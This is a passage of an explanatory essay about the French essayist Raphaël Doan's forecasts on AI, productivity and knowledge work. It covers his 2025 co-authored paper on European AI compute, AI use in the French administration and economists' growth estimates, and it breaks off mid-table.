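# Raphaël Doan on AI, productivity and the future of knowledge work

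## Who Raphaël Doan is and where he writes about AI and the economy

Raphaël Doan is a French essayist, historian of antiquity and senior civil servant who writes about technology and Rome. In February 2025 he and two co-authors forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would augment or automate most routine cognitive tasks in the economy of 2030–2035, and compared the resulting upheaval to the Industrial Revolution. The forecast mainly concerns knowledge work, meaning paid work whose main product is information, judgement or text, such as law, administration, research or programming.

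Doan trained as a classicist and an administrator, not an economist. His views on AI are spread across a newsletter, a policy paper, interviews and press essays. Only the policy paper sets out an economic forecast at any length, so it matters who wrote each text, when, and why.

### A classicist in the civil service

Doan studied at the École normale supérieure and the École nationale d'administration (ENA) and holds a degree in classical literature, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank that has published his work. The École normale supérieure admits students by competitive exam and prepares many of them for research and teaching. The ENA trained senior French officials until a new institute replaced it in 2022. The author line on Doan's newsletter lists him as first deputy mayor of Le Pecq, a town west of Paris.

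His early books are about ancient politics and its later parallels. *Quand Rome inventait le populisme* ("When Rome Invented Populism", 2019) is about the populist politicians of the Roman Republic. *Le Rêve de l'assimilation* ("The Dream of Assimilation", 2021) traces the idea that a state can turn foreigners into full members of its culture, from ancient Greece to the present. He has also written *Le Siècle d'Auguste*, on the age of the emperor Augustus.

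In January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Doan founded Vestigia with Arthur Chevallier and Baptiste Roger-Lacan. PCA-STREAM's *Raphaël Doan*, a profile on the website of a Paris architecture practice that also runs a magazine, describes Vestigia as a laboratory for using new technologies, above all AI, to renew the discovery of history. That May, he published *Si Rome n'avait pas chuté* ("If Rome Had Not Fallen"), a counterfactual history that he wrote and illustrated with AI. Doan had therefore tried AI in his own work nearly two years before he signed a paper about its effect on other people's work. That experience is useful, but it comes from a single unusual job, in which an author chooses the project and can discard the AI's mistakes.

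### The newsletter

Doan publishes a Substack newsletter, *Technoclassicisme*, which he describes as being about technology, or classicism and letters, or both at once. Its visible issues seem to focus on subjects other than AI and the economy, despite its title.

By June 2026 the newsletter had 29 issues, all free, according to Reletter's *Technoclassicisme*, an entry in a directory of newsletters. Reletter labels it a weekly, although the latest posts came roughly two months apart. It lists four of them, with their opening lines:

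- "Polymarket sous Louis XV", from about March 2026, takes its title from a website where people bet on future events. It opens on 22 April 1769, when a man named Antoine Le Bel lost a wager with a friend over whether Madame du Barry, the king's new favourite, would be presented at court that day.
- "Les plus grands geeks de l'histoire", from about January 2026, and its English version, "The Biggest Geeks in History", begin with the costumes that the painter Jacques-Louis David designed for revolutionary officials in 1794.
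- "L'an deux mille soixante-quinze – Partie I" ("The Year 2075, Part I"), from about November 2025, starts from the monument to Newton that the architect Étienne-Louis Boullée drew in 1784. Doan finds Boullée's designs more futuristic than the novel of anticipation that Louis-Sébastien Mercier wrote in the same period.

All four posts open in the eighteenth century. Two have a technological theme in the title and one concerns the future, but no title or opening line mentions AI, employment, wages or growth. The essay on 2075 is the most likely to contain an economic forecast, but a title and two sentences about an architect aren't enough to attribute one to Doan. Reletter gives no titles for the other 25 issues. The four posts do show Doan's method of interpreting new technology through old precedents, which he and his co-authors also used when they drew on the Industrial Revolution.

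### The February 2025 policy paper

Doan makes the economic case most fully in *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*, which he wrote with the economist Antoine Levy and the AI researcher Victor Storchan. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques published it on 10 February 2025. On the same day, heads of state and company executives met in Paris for a two-day summit on AI. The day before, President Emmanuel Macron had announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI. A few weeks earlier, at the White House, OpenAI and its partners had presented Stargate, a plan for 500 billion dollars of private investment in American data centres.

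Doan, Levy and Storchan wanted Europe to respond in kind. Their argument rests on compute, the processing power that AI models need for training and for daily use, and they ask governments and private investors to pay for a great deal of it. France, in their plan, would have about 5 to 6 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2028, and Europe 20 gigawatts by 2030. (Engineers measure data centres by the electric power they draw.)

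To raise the money, they would redirect unspent funds from the European Union's post-pandemic recovery programme and issue new joint European bonds. They would adjust the capital rules for insurers and banks so that pension and life-insurance savings could be invested in data centres, and they would open tax-favoured "AI funds" to ordinary savers. By their count, a data centre in France takes at least five years to set up, so they want faster permits. They also want data centres to have priority access to the country's nuclear electricity. They accept that Europe would have to give up other projects to do this.

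The figures are rough. The three put the French bill at 200 to 250 billion euros in their summary, more than twice Macron's sum, and at 250 to 300 billion in the body of the paper. Both ranges fit their price of 40 to 50 billion euros per gigawatt for the newest chips, which gives 200 to 300 billion. They put the European bill at 500 to 700 billion, but twenty gigawatts at that price would cost 800 billion to a trillion. Older chips, which they price at 15 to 23 billion per gigawatt, could explain the difference, but they do not make that calculation. They concede that "we can argue about the calculation and the underlying assumptions", and they may have wanted only orders of magnitude for a call to action published on the first day of a summit.

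The purpose of the paper matters more for its forecasts than for its budget. Someone who expected AI to spread slowly through firms over twenty or thirty years would see little reason to build 20 gigawatts by 2030. The case for spending at once depends on the change being large and near, which is how Doan, Levy and Storchan describe it. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, and they may well have come to the policy because they already believed the forecast. But they were writing to persuade governments and investors, and that kind of paper didn't require them to set out a slower scenario or attach probabilities to their dates.

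They also write that automating whatever cognitive tasks can be automated is "too important a challenge" for Europeans to leave to anyone else. This is a political goal as well as a prediction, and a reader can accept either one without the other.

Doan, Levy and Storchan signed the Groupe d'études géopolitiques paper together, and it doesn't say who wrote what, so its forecasts belong to all three. Assigning the economics to Levy, the hardware to Storchan and the historical comparisons to Doan would be guesswork. By signing, Doan committed himself to the thesis that AI will transform most routine cognitive work within about a decade and that Europe must own the machines that do it. It is less clear that he would defend each date and adjective if he were writing alone.

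### Interviews and press essays

Doan speaks in his own name mostly about culture and scholarship. Around the time of the Paris summit, he gave PCA-STREAM a podcast interview on using AI to tell history. He discussed how AI helps researchers process archives, translate lost languages and decipher burnt texts. He said it is "revolutionizing our relation to history" by opening archives that nobody could decipher before.

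Doan is describing a kind of knowledge work that he does himself. His account has little economic content, but his examples show two different effects of AI. Software saves hours when it sorts an archive faster than a historian could. It can also recover texts that no historian could read, which adds to the world's knowledge without replacing anyone's labour. Forecasts about AI and jobs tend to focus on the first effect.

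The latest of his press essays, *Et l'IA créa* ("And AI Created"), is also the boldest about what AI can do. It appeared on 10 August 2026 in *Causeur*, a French opinion magazine. In it, Doan (2026) considers whether AI is merely frozen knowledge. He accepts the sceptics' premise that the models rest on statistical algorithms trained on existing data, calling it incontestable. According to the magazine's introduction, new models solve mathematical puzzles, write poems and have imitation emotions, and artists must learn to live with this inventive force. Editors often write such introductions, so the wording may not be Doan's.

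The essay is about creation, so it bears on the economic question only indirectly. If AI can only rearrange what people have already written, it should be limited mostly to routine office work, but that limit is much less certain if AI can invent. Still, arguing that a machine can write a poem is not the same as forecasting how many people will earn a living from writing.

### The economic terms

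Arguments about AI and employment often go wrong because people use one word, especially *job*, for several things. In August 2026, *IA et Travail*, a paper on AI and work from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, called the debate badly framed and set out to look beyond the posts AI threatens to the tasks it transforms. Doan, Levy and Storchan also made their forecast about tasks.

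A *task* is one of the activities that make up a job. Suppose a lawyer works 40 hours a week and her firm adopts an AI system. The hours below are invented for illustration.

| Task | Hours before | Hours after | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | 10 | 0 | Automation |
| Researching case law | 8 | 5 | Augmentation |
| Drafting contracts | 8 | 6 | Augmentation |
| Meeting clients | 8 | 8 | None |
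| Appearing in court | 6 | 6 | None |
| Total | 40 | 25 | |

*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect. Here AI could affect three tasks out of five, or 60 per cent. An analyst who counted hours instead would get 26 out of 40, or 65 per cent. Both figures measure how much of the lawyer's work AI could affect, not whether she will keep her job.

*Automation* means that AI does the task in place of a person. In the example, the system reviews the documents instead of the lawyer. *Augmentation* means that AI helps while the person still does the task, as when the lawyer researches and drafts faster. The difference matters a great deal to the people concerned, but a forecast that most tasks will be "augmented or automated" doesn't distinguish between them. SKEMA Publika also warns that not every employee will be augmented.

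*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. The lawyer now does in 25 hours what used to take 40, so her output per hour has risen by 60 per cent. She might use the 15 spare hours to take on more clients, or she might go home earlier. A firm with eight such lawyers might instead notice that five could handle the same caseload. The productivity figure is the same in all three cases, so a forecast of higher productivity does not by itself imply a forecast of unemployment.

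*Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Economists calculate it by dividing output by a weighted combination of the two. A common version gives capital a weight of one third, roughly its share of income in rich economies:

TFP = output ÷ (capital^(1/3) × hours^(2/3))

Suppose the lawyer still works 40 hours by taking on new cases, so output rises by 60 per cent, but her firm had to increase its capital by 30 per cent to buy the computers and software. Labour productivity rises by 60 per cent, but TFP rises by only about 47 per cent (1.6 divided by the cube root of 1.3), because the extra equipment accounts for the rest.

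The two measures could diverge considerably in an economy that is about to spend hundreds of billions on data centres. Doan, Levy and Storchan promise "massive" productivity gains without specifying which measure they mean. They are also imprecise about past growth. They write in their summary that European productivity has grown half as fast as American productivity since 2000, but the comparison in the body of the paper is of real disposable income per person, which has grown twice as fast in the United States. That income also depends on how many people work, how many hours they work, and taxes and benefits.

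## Which knowledge work Doan expects AI to change

Doan, Levy and Storchan give two different versions of their central forecast in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques paper. The summary says AI will augment or automate "the majority of cognitive, industrial, and administrative tasks" by 2030. The body says it will do this for the majority of *routine cognitive* tasks in the economy of 2030–2035. The summary version is much bolder because it includes industrial tasks and the difficult parts of cognitive work, and expects the change up to five years sooner.

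Hasty editing may explain the difference. The later date also appears a few lines further down in the summary, where the three expect AI to be ubiquitous in every sector by 2030–2035. It seems fairer to hold Doan to the version in the body, because that is where they give their examples. But he also signed the summary, which is often the only part of a policy paper that ministers and investors read.

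### What each version requires

Both versions are forecasts about use as well as ability. If a model could translate every letter a ministry receives but the ministry never adopted it, the forecast would be wrong.

It is also unclear how to count a "majority of tasks". Suppose an office does ten kinds of task and AI helps with six of them, but those six take up only a third of the working week. The forecast is then right only if one counts kinds of task rather than hours. Doan, Levy and Storchan do not say how much help amounts to augmentation, either. The forecast is easy to satisfy if it includes a clerk who asks a chatbot to rephrase one email a week, but much harder if the clerk has to finish the work noticeably faster or better.

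The three apply the word "routine" to document analysis, data processing, translation, writing, programming, information searches and "micro-decision making". Some of this work is only partly routine. Programming, for example, can mean correcting a web form or designing a payment system. They also cannot mean only work that follows fixed rules, because older software already does much of that. In *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a report for French government inspectorates, Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) note that such software handles repetitive processes but works poorly on free-form text and complex letters. Language models can work on that material. "Routine" is best read here as "frequent and fairly predictable".

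For the summary version to be true, AI would also have to help with most of the less predictable work, such as negotiating a settlement or judging whether a witness is credible. It is less clear what the summary means by industrial tasks. The paper's factory examples are optimising production lines, detecting anomalies and planning maintenance, which involve analysis or planning rather than lifting, welding or assembly. If "industrial" refers only to a factory's desk work, the two versions differ less than they seem to. If it includes manual work, the forecast depends on robots as well as language models, and the examples don't support it.

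### Automation and augmentation in the paper's examples

The three authors don't say which tasks they expect AI to take over and which they expect it only to speed up, but the wording of their examples gives some clues.

| Work | What they expect | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms' accounting, customer service and human resources | AI assistants automate these processes | Automation |
| Law | Models analyse case law, prepare tailor-made contracts and detect regulatory inconsistencies | Automation as written; augmentation if a lawyer checks the result |
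| Manufacturing | Models optimise production lines, detect anomalies and plan maintenance | Mostly automation |
| Construction | Models analyse sensor data continuously to foresee hazards and sequence work | Automation, partly of work that nobody does now |
| Architecture | Architects generate and test thousands of variations of a plan | Augmentation |
| Plumbing and electrical work | Tradespeople use assistants to diagnose faults, suggest repairs and model missing parts | Augmentation |
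| Document analysis, translation and programming | AI augments or automates most of these tasks | Unspecified |

Architects, plumbers and electricians still have work to do in these examples, since they are the ones using the AI. No lawyer appears in the sentence about contracts, but that doesn't necessarily mean lawyers would have no work, because a client may still want one to take responsibility for the contract.

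The last row matters most for knowledge work because translation and programming are whole occupations. The same model can produce a finished translation for a company that no longer hires a translator, or a first draft that a translator corrects. The outcome depends on how good the model is, what the client will pay for, and how serious an error would be.

In some of the other examples, AI would save little labour. Architects don't draw thousands of versions of a house by hand, and site engineers don't read every sensor all day, so AI might make the building better or safer without reducing anyone's work.

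### Employment

Doan doesn't predict job losses in his January 2025 interview with PCA-STREAM, and he and his co-authors don't predict them in their account of the economy of 2030–2035. They give no unemployment rate or number of jobs lost or created. The latest newsletter issues that Reletter lists don't appear to be about employment either.

The forecast doesn't imply job losses, since it would come true even if AI only helped people with routine cognitive tasks. Even fully automating a task need not displace anyone. In Plaisir, a town west of Paris, the municipal services missed 55 per cent of calls before they had a chatbot and miss 8 per cent with it, according to Cunéo and colleagues. The chatbot automates answering the telephone, but many of the calls it takes would previously have gone unanswered. The town could therefore need as many staff as before, or more if the extra callers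 then ask for services.

Doan (2025) comes closest to a general statement on employment in *Using AI to tell history*, the PCA-STREAM interview, where he said, "I don't think AI will replace anything". He was talking about historians' tools, which he said AI would join, so the remark doesn't show that he thinks jobs in other fields, such as accounting, are safe. Later in the interview, he said that AI could change a lot in people's work once it was reliable enough.

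### Historical research and creative work

Doan's examples from the study of history show how much the effect of AI can vary within one profession. A historian of the Second World War may have too many archives to read. AI can search them by meaning and find relevant passages that don't contain the expected word. Historians of antiquity, Doan's own field, have so few texts that searching them is rarely the problem.

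AI would also help where sources are scarce or hard to read. Medievalists working on the archives of Notre-Dame cathedral launched a programme to scan and transcribe the manuscripts with AI. Doan estimates that the software can do in hours or days what might take a few doctoral students years. This is automation, but few people can read the manuscripts, and many of the texts would otherwise have stayed unread. In the Vesuvius Challenge, a competition to read papyrus scrolls charred by the eruption of Vesuvius, entrants used 3D scans to separate the rolled layers and pick out the ink. They recovered part of a lost Epicurean text.

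Doan's optimism is well founded in these cases because historians have a huge backlog of documents to transcribe, and cheaper transcription lets them get through more of it. A small firm, by contrast, doesn't want many more sets of accounts, however cheap they become. The accounting example in the policy paper therefore gives more reason to worry about jobs than anything Doan says about archives.

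His experience of creative work is more mixed. In *Si Rome n'avait pas chuté*, AI wrote most of the fictional part of each chapter, and Doan wrote the commentary himself. He chose a counterfactual history partly because the model kept making things up, which did no harm in an invented past. The model also tended to copy the real nineteenth century when he asked it for a Roman industrial revolution, and he admits its prose was not the most refined.

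He had a similar result with a model trained on Napoleon's speeches. Its answers sounded like Napoleon, and mentioned Austerlitz when someone asked about smoothies, but they didn't reliably reflect what Napoleon would have thought. Doan defends this sort of pastiche as useful training for writers. But invention is no advantage to an employer who needs a correct answer, so the book is a poor guide to most office work.

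By August 2026 Doan was making a larger claim for AI. The title of his *Causeur* essay, "And AI Created", suggests that he rejects the view that AI is only frozen knowledge. The magazine advises artists to learn to live with AI, which implies that there will still be artists but not that they will earn as much, since an illustrator can coexist with an image model and still lose half her commissions to it. Doan used AI to make the false museum photographs, frescoes and film stills for his Roman project. A publisher might otherwise have paid an illustrator for some of these images, but more likely would have done without them.

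### The French administration

Doan, who works in public administration, expects AI to suit it. Much of the state's work, he says in the interview, is creating, analysing and modifying text. He made this case to the French Senate's foresight delegation, most of whose members did not use language models. He also gave the closing talk at a forum for legal professionals, according to Lamy Liaisons' press dossier *Forum Éclaireurs du droit* (2025). The talk was called "Clio, Thémis et l'IA", after the muse of history and the goddess of justice.

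Doan thinks laws are too vague, and real cases too varied, for a conventional algorithm to apply them mechanically, so he rejects the comparison between law and computer code. He considers language models more promising because they work in everyday language, as legislators do. He thinks they may one day be good at *legistics*, the drafting of laws and decrees, which he studied at the ENA, and that they could also help make the law more accessible to citizens.

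He adds that law, unlike nuclear physics, can tolerate some error, because judges and lawyers often make mistakes and courts interpret the same law differently. This is the weakest part of his argument, because good-faith disagreement between courts about what a statute means is different from a model inventing a precedent, which is an error. A faulty system for deciding benefits can also repeat one mistake across thousands of files. Cunéo and colleagues cite the Dutch child benefit scandal as a warning about automation, and point out that European law classes many of the AI systems administrations are likely to use as "high-risk".

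The Prime Minister's office asked the inspectors about productivity, and they met more than 300 people for their report. They estimate that 13 to 20 per cent of French public-sector jobs are significantly exposed to AI. About half of officials have very little exposure because they work directly with the public, like teachers during lessons or police officers on the ground. This is compatible with Doan's forecast if "administrative tasks" means paperwork, but the summary version looks doubtful if the phrase means everything public servants do.

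Some of the administrations that do use AI have made large gains. The legal directorate of the economic and financial ministries has halved the time it spends on document research. Staff on a public-service programme, *Services publics +*, used AI document search to cut their average response time from 19 days to three. The government's procurement department forecasts that buyers will save more than 60 per cent of the time they spend looking for suppliers. The policy paper lists both information searches and document analysis as routine tasks, and these cases are mostly augmentation. But departments may be more likely to report their results when AI has worked well, and Cunéo and colleagues say the extent of the productivity gains is debated and difficult to measure.

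These successes have not spread evenly. The ministries that answered the inspectors each have between one and 15 AI tools in use. Nearly three quarters of municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants have no AI project. In 2024 the government announced that an assistant named Albert would become the standard tool for all public staff. That didn't happen, and the trial of its successor is limited to 10,000 users.

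Money is part of the problem, but the sums involved are far smaller than the hundreds of billions that Doan, Levy and Storchan want for data centres. Between 2023 and 2025, the state's digital directorate, the ministries and the national employment agency together committed about 54 million euros to AI. More chips would do little for officials whose ministries haven't approved an AI assistant.

Large French companies have gone further. One insurer uses AI to categorise and route 15 million customer conversations a year. A bank chose only eight uses, but it overhauled the processes involved and consolidated the departments that handle claims before giving them chatbots. These examples support Doan's expectation that AI will reach ordinary office work. They also suggest that a firm may have to reorganise to benefit much from AI, which takes time even when the software works.

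The best defence of Doan's forecast is that it is for 2030 at the earliest, while all this evidence dates from 2026 or earlier and AI is still improving. In January 2025 Doan said the models were not yet reliable enough. He expected them to become so in combination with other software, but called this "a matter of intuition", a caution missing from the policy paper published eleven days later. He also said the tools would have to be cheap to raise productivity widely. According to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques paper, the cost of running a model of a given ability had fallen tenfold a year for three years. If that continued, work that cost 100 euros in 2025 would cost 10 cents in 2028.

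Official figures may also understate how much public servants already use AI. Cunéo and colleagues cite a September 2025 survey by an association of senior local-government managers, in which 40 per cent of local authority staff used AI tools without permission. Some foreign administrations are starting to use agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human help. Estonia and South Korea want to move gradually from tools that assist officials to systems that perform administrative tasks under supervision.

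This is a good argument for the body version of the forecast, at least if most of the change is augmentation. It is a weaker argument for the summary version, because better models won't by themselves put a ministry's records in order or reorganise its departments. Doan was convinced that public bodies would end up using AI a great deal, but he also expected "enormous inertia" in them. 2035 is a much safer date than 2030, given his own account of how administrations behave.

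## How large and how fast Doan expects the change to be

In the Groupe d'études géopolitiques paper, Doan, Levy and Storchan write that industrialisation took a hundred years to change "the anthropological balance of Europe and the world", and that AI promises upheaval "on a comparable scale, but in a much shorter time frame". Doan has not given a growth rate for the AI economy or a date for the end of the upheaval.

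This is hard to test. "Anthropological balance" presumably covers how people live and work, not only how much they produce, so no single statistic could show that AI had matched the Industrial Revolution. "Much shorter" than a century could mean ten years or forty. The three give 2030–2035 as the dates for AI's spread through every sector and most routine cognitive work. A society can still be adapting to a technology long after it has spread everywhere, so Doan has not forecast a completed industrial revolution by 2035.

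### The argument of the 2025 paper

The comparison belongs to an argument for building data centres:

1. Language models become infrastructure, like electricity or the internet, and most production comes to depend on them.
2. Access to compute therefore becomes as critical to production as access to coal was in the Industrial Revolution.
3. The upheaval is as large as the Industrial Revolution, and much faster.
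4. The productivity gains go mainly to economies that hold compute and leave out the "GPU-poor". (GPUs are the graphics processors that run most AI models.)
5. Europe must therefore build its own compute.

Most of the evidence Doan, Levy and Storchan give is about Europe's shortage of compute and what it would cost to fix. They put Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 4 to 5 per cent, or about 0.25 gigawatts, against roughly 70 per cent for the United States. They give examples, from accounting to plumbing, to support their claim that most production will depend on AI, but no figures on how many firms use it or what they gain. They give no evidence for the coal comparison or for how fast they expect the change to happen.

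The figures supporting the claim about who gains concern the past. According to the three, lower productivity explains about 70 per cent of the gap in GDP per person between Europe and the United States. Most of that gap is older than language models, so the figure is evidence that Europe has a productivity problem but not that data centres would solve it.

In the French edition, *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive*, Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025) write that the gains will go *d'abord* ("first") to economies with compute, where the English edition has "primarily". If those economies only gain first, the others can catch up later. In both languages, the summary makes the much stronger claim that Europe will not benefit from the massive gains at all without its own infrastructure.

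That is hard to believe, because a lack of domestic compute has not kept AI out of European companies. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that 37 per cent of European firms use AI in their work, and 66 per cent in Finland, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), a Danish news report. The figures may include firms that barely use AI, and they don't measure how much firms gain from it.

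### Is compute like coal?

Countries without coal could import it. Italy had very little and industrialised largely on British coal, although its manufacturers paid more than their British rivals because coal is heavy and expensive to ship. Compute is far easier to import. A firm in Lyon can send a contract to a data centre in Virginia and have a summary back within seconds. The three point out that companies tend to put inference data centres near their users to reduce delays. But an American company can build one in Europe. By their count, Europe hosts 18 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, and European companies own less than 5 per cent of that.

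Three months after the policy paper, Ifri (2025), a French think tank on international relations, argued for relying on foreign suppliers. It reasoned that American technology companies are in an investment race that none of them can risk leaving, so they offer Europe increasingly favourable access to their tools. Ifri concluded that Europe should use this access and concentrate on adopting AI rather than seek sovereignty over the underlying infrastructure.

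Falling prices support this case too. In the three years before the paper, using a model of a given ability became ten times cheaper each year, which never happened with coal. Doan, Levy and Storchan reply that companies at the frontier keep finding ways to use more compute. The cost of training the most advanced models rises by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and "reasoning" models perform better when they do more computation on each question. This is true of the frontier, but their forecast is about routine work. An insurer that sorts letters may not need the best model, and the three themselves mention that some models can run on a phone or in a car.

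Their better answer is that a foreign supplier could cut Europe off because of geopolitical tension, sanctions or a change of company strategy, and that this could "paralyze whole swathes" of its economy. They argue that in ten years health care, energy and defence would not function properly without AI. They cite American restrictions on chip exports, which affected parts of Europe as well as China. Imported coal carried the same risk, and Italy ran severely short of it during the First World War.

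Events since then have strengthened this part of the argument. By late November 2026, President Trump was restricting foreign access to advanced models and China was proposing export controls, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). Von der Leyen warned that a Europe reliant on foreign AI would be "at the mercy of others". In a June report quoted in McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the Commission said the EU's top five cloud providers were all American and identified risks to the continuity of service.

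Still, building data centres would only partly solve the problem. Doan, Levy and Storchan base their price on chips from Nvidia, an American company. If the United States banned further exports, chips already installed in France would keep working, whereas a rented service could stop the same day. Owning chips would therefore give Europe time, but Europe would remain dependent because chips age and have to be replaced. The chips would also be of little use if Washington withheld American models and Europe had no good ones of its own. That is one reason to want enough compute in France for three to five world-class AI developers, as Doan, Levy and Storchan do.

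They also define the French target by territory, so a data centre near Paris would count even if an American company owned it and could switch off the service. If the danger is that hospitals and power grids stop working, a smaller reserve under European control might protect them better than a larger share of the world's compute under foreign control.

### How fast a society can change

The claim about speed has less support. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They criticise AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years and ignore the organisations and rules that stand in the way.

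Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They don't treat this limit as permanent, and ask whether drug testing itself could become faster. They are equally critical of people who would protect existing professions and procedures from any disruption.

A century's upheaval in "a much shorter time frame" sounds close to the view they attack. However, Doan, Levy and Storchan don't rely on superintelligence, and they take very seriously some obstacles that delay the supply of compute, namely permits, grid connections and finance. They say almost nothing about the obstacles inside the firms that are supposed to use it, such as retraining staff, reorganising departments or deciding who is liable for a mistake.

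Their numbers have the same gap. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50 per cent a year for five years, or more than sevenfold in total. A ministry could buy seven times as many servers and still process its files the same way. Doan knows this, since he predicted "enormous inertia" in public bodies days before the paper came out.

He and his co-authors could have made a better argument for rapid change. The Industrial Revolution required new mines, factories and railways, while AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. This should make adoption much quicker, and adoption by 37 per cent of European firms is high for a technology that few people used before late 2022. Already having the devices does less to speed up the reorganisation that follows.

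Kapoor and colleagues don't settle how fast the change will be either, and they still intend to measure it. They wrote their essay to launch STABL, a research organisation that will study how AI spreads and what holds it back. They report a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

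Much routine office work is on the easier side of that divide, so Doan's forecast about routine tasks could come true on time even if the comparison with the Industrial Revolution failed or took several more decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor had already classed electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, however transformative. Doan, Levy and Storchan compare AI to both. Slow change would be compatible with that comparison but not with the one to a compressed Industrial Revolution.

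### An industrial revolution in Rome

Doan had already imagined an industrial revolution in *Si Rome n'avait pas chuté*, which PCA-STREAM says was presented as the first history book written and illustrated with AI. According to a 2024 review by Médiadix, a library training centre at Paris Nanterre University, the Romans invent the steam engine and the book follows the upheavals in their society. As in the policy paper, the machine comes first and society adjusts to it.

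Real Roman history gives reason to doubt that order. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun when steam escaped from it, and no industrial revolution followed. To have that effect, an invention also needs people with a reason to use it and the means to build it at scale. Doan, a historian of antiquity, almost certainly knew this, and a counterfactual has to begin by changing something. AI also wrote most of the story and tended to fall back on the real nineteenth century, so the plot is weak evidence of his own view of technology.

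The title may be better evidence, since it links industrialisation to the survival of an empire. The stakes are similar in the policy paper, which says that Europe "would lose all ability to shape its own economic and social destiny" if it relied on other countries' data centres. In both, Doan seems at least as interested in how the Industrial Revolution affects power as in how it affects productivity.

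The opening of his newsletter essay on the year 2075 doesn't make the forecast any more precise.

### The European target and its price

Doan, Levy and Storchan want Europe to have 16 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2030, in line with its share of the world economy. They say the aim is to cover Europe's essential inference needs, but Europe's share of world GDP is not an estimate of those needs. They convert the 16 per cent into 20 gigawatts, eighty times Europe's capacity at the time.

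Converting 16 per cent to 20 gigawatts does not fit their own figures. They expect AI to use about 40 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, and 16 per cent of that is 6.4. They also cite a projection that AI will use 56 gigawatts in the United States alone by 2028, about 70 per cent of the world total, which implies that worldwide use will already be 80 gigawatts that year. Twenty gigawatts is 16 per cent of 125, which is close to the 130 they expect for all data centres in 2030, so they may have used the wrong total. But AI alone could still reach 125 gigawatts by 2030 if the projection for the United States is right and growth continues.

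| World AI capacity | Where the figure comes from | Europe's 16 per cent | Cost at €40–50 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GW | Their estimate for 2030 | 6.4 GW | €256–320 billion |
| 80 GW | Implied by their American projection for 2028 | 12.8 GW | €512–640 billion |
| 125 GW | Implied by their 20 GW target | 20 GW | €800–1,000 billion |

The French edition raises the estimated cost for Europe from the English edition's 500–700 billion euros to 600–850 billion, the top of which only just reaches the bottom of the range for 20 gigawatts of the newest chips. For France, it gives 250 to 300 billion throughout, or about 50 billion per gigawatt for a target of 5 to 6 gigawatts. The English edition's figure for Europe works out at 25 to 35 billion per gigawatt, little more than half the figure for France. The three also cite estimates that data centres cost 1.5 to 2 times as much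 to set up in Europe as in the United States, so the actual cost could be higher still.

If a data centre takes at least five years to set up, one begun on the day the paper came out would open in 2030 at the earliest, two years after the French target date. Even if the money is available, the plan depends on faster permits.

European policy has since moved a long way towards the three authors' target. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe have 15 per cent of world AI compute by 2030. By the end of November the EU was aiming for the same share, according to NewsIreland.EU, which describes it as a tripling. That implies Europe has about 5 per cent now, hardly more than in early 2025, because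 the rest of the world has been building compute too.

Funding is much further behind. Von der Leyen puts the investment Europe needs at 500 billion euros or more, most of it private. The Commission plans seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. It is offering 10 billion euros in public funds and hopes investors will add another 20 billion. McNeil reports that the gigafactories would more than double the computing power of the EU's network of 19 AI data centres. But at Doan, Levy and Storchan's price per gigawatt, 30 billion euros would buy only 0.6 to 0.75 gigawatts, less than 4 per cent of their target.

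People who agree on a share of compute can still disagree about where the gains will come from. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). But he expects the winner to be the society "best at putting AI to work", not the region with the most powerful AI. The September proposal, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), explicitly leaves out how to support adoption. Doan, Levy and Storchan also say little about this, although the productivity gains they expect depend on adoption.

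## How Doan's expectations compare with economists' forecasts

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth, but few expect anything close to an industrial revolution. Haskel and Corrado, two economists who study investment in software and other intangible assets, cite forecasts of how much AI will add to annual labour productivity growth over the next decade. These range from 0.12 percentage points, from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to 3.5, from the consultancy McKinsey. After ten years, the lowest forecast would raise output per hour by about 1 per cent and the highest by about 40 per cent.

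### The formula behind the forecasts

Most of these forecasters use a version of one calculation:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

It is an approximation that follows from a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of the economy's tasks by 20 per cent, total costs fall by 2 per cent, and the same workers and machines can produce about 2 per cent more. This calculation weights tasks by their value, which avoids the ambiguity in Doan's "majority of tasks".

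Acemoglu applied the formula to AI in 2024. He started from an estimate that AI could speed up tasks worth 19.9 per cent of GDP, and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23 per cent of them within ten years. That leaves tasks worth 4.6 per cent of GDP. He put the average saving on these at 14.4 per cent, so TFP would rise by 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a result about ten times as large. They split it into four inputs:

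| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
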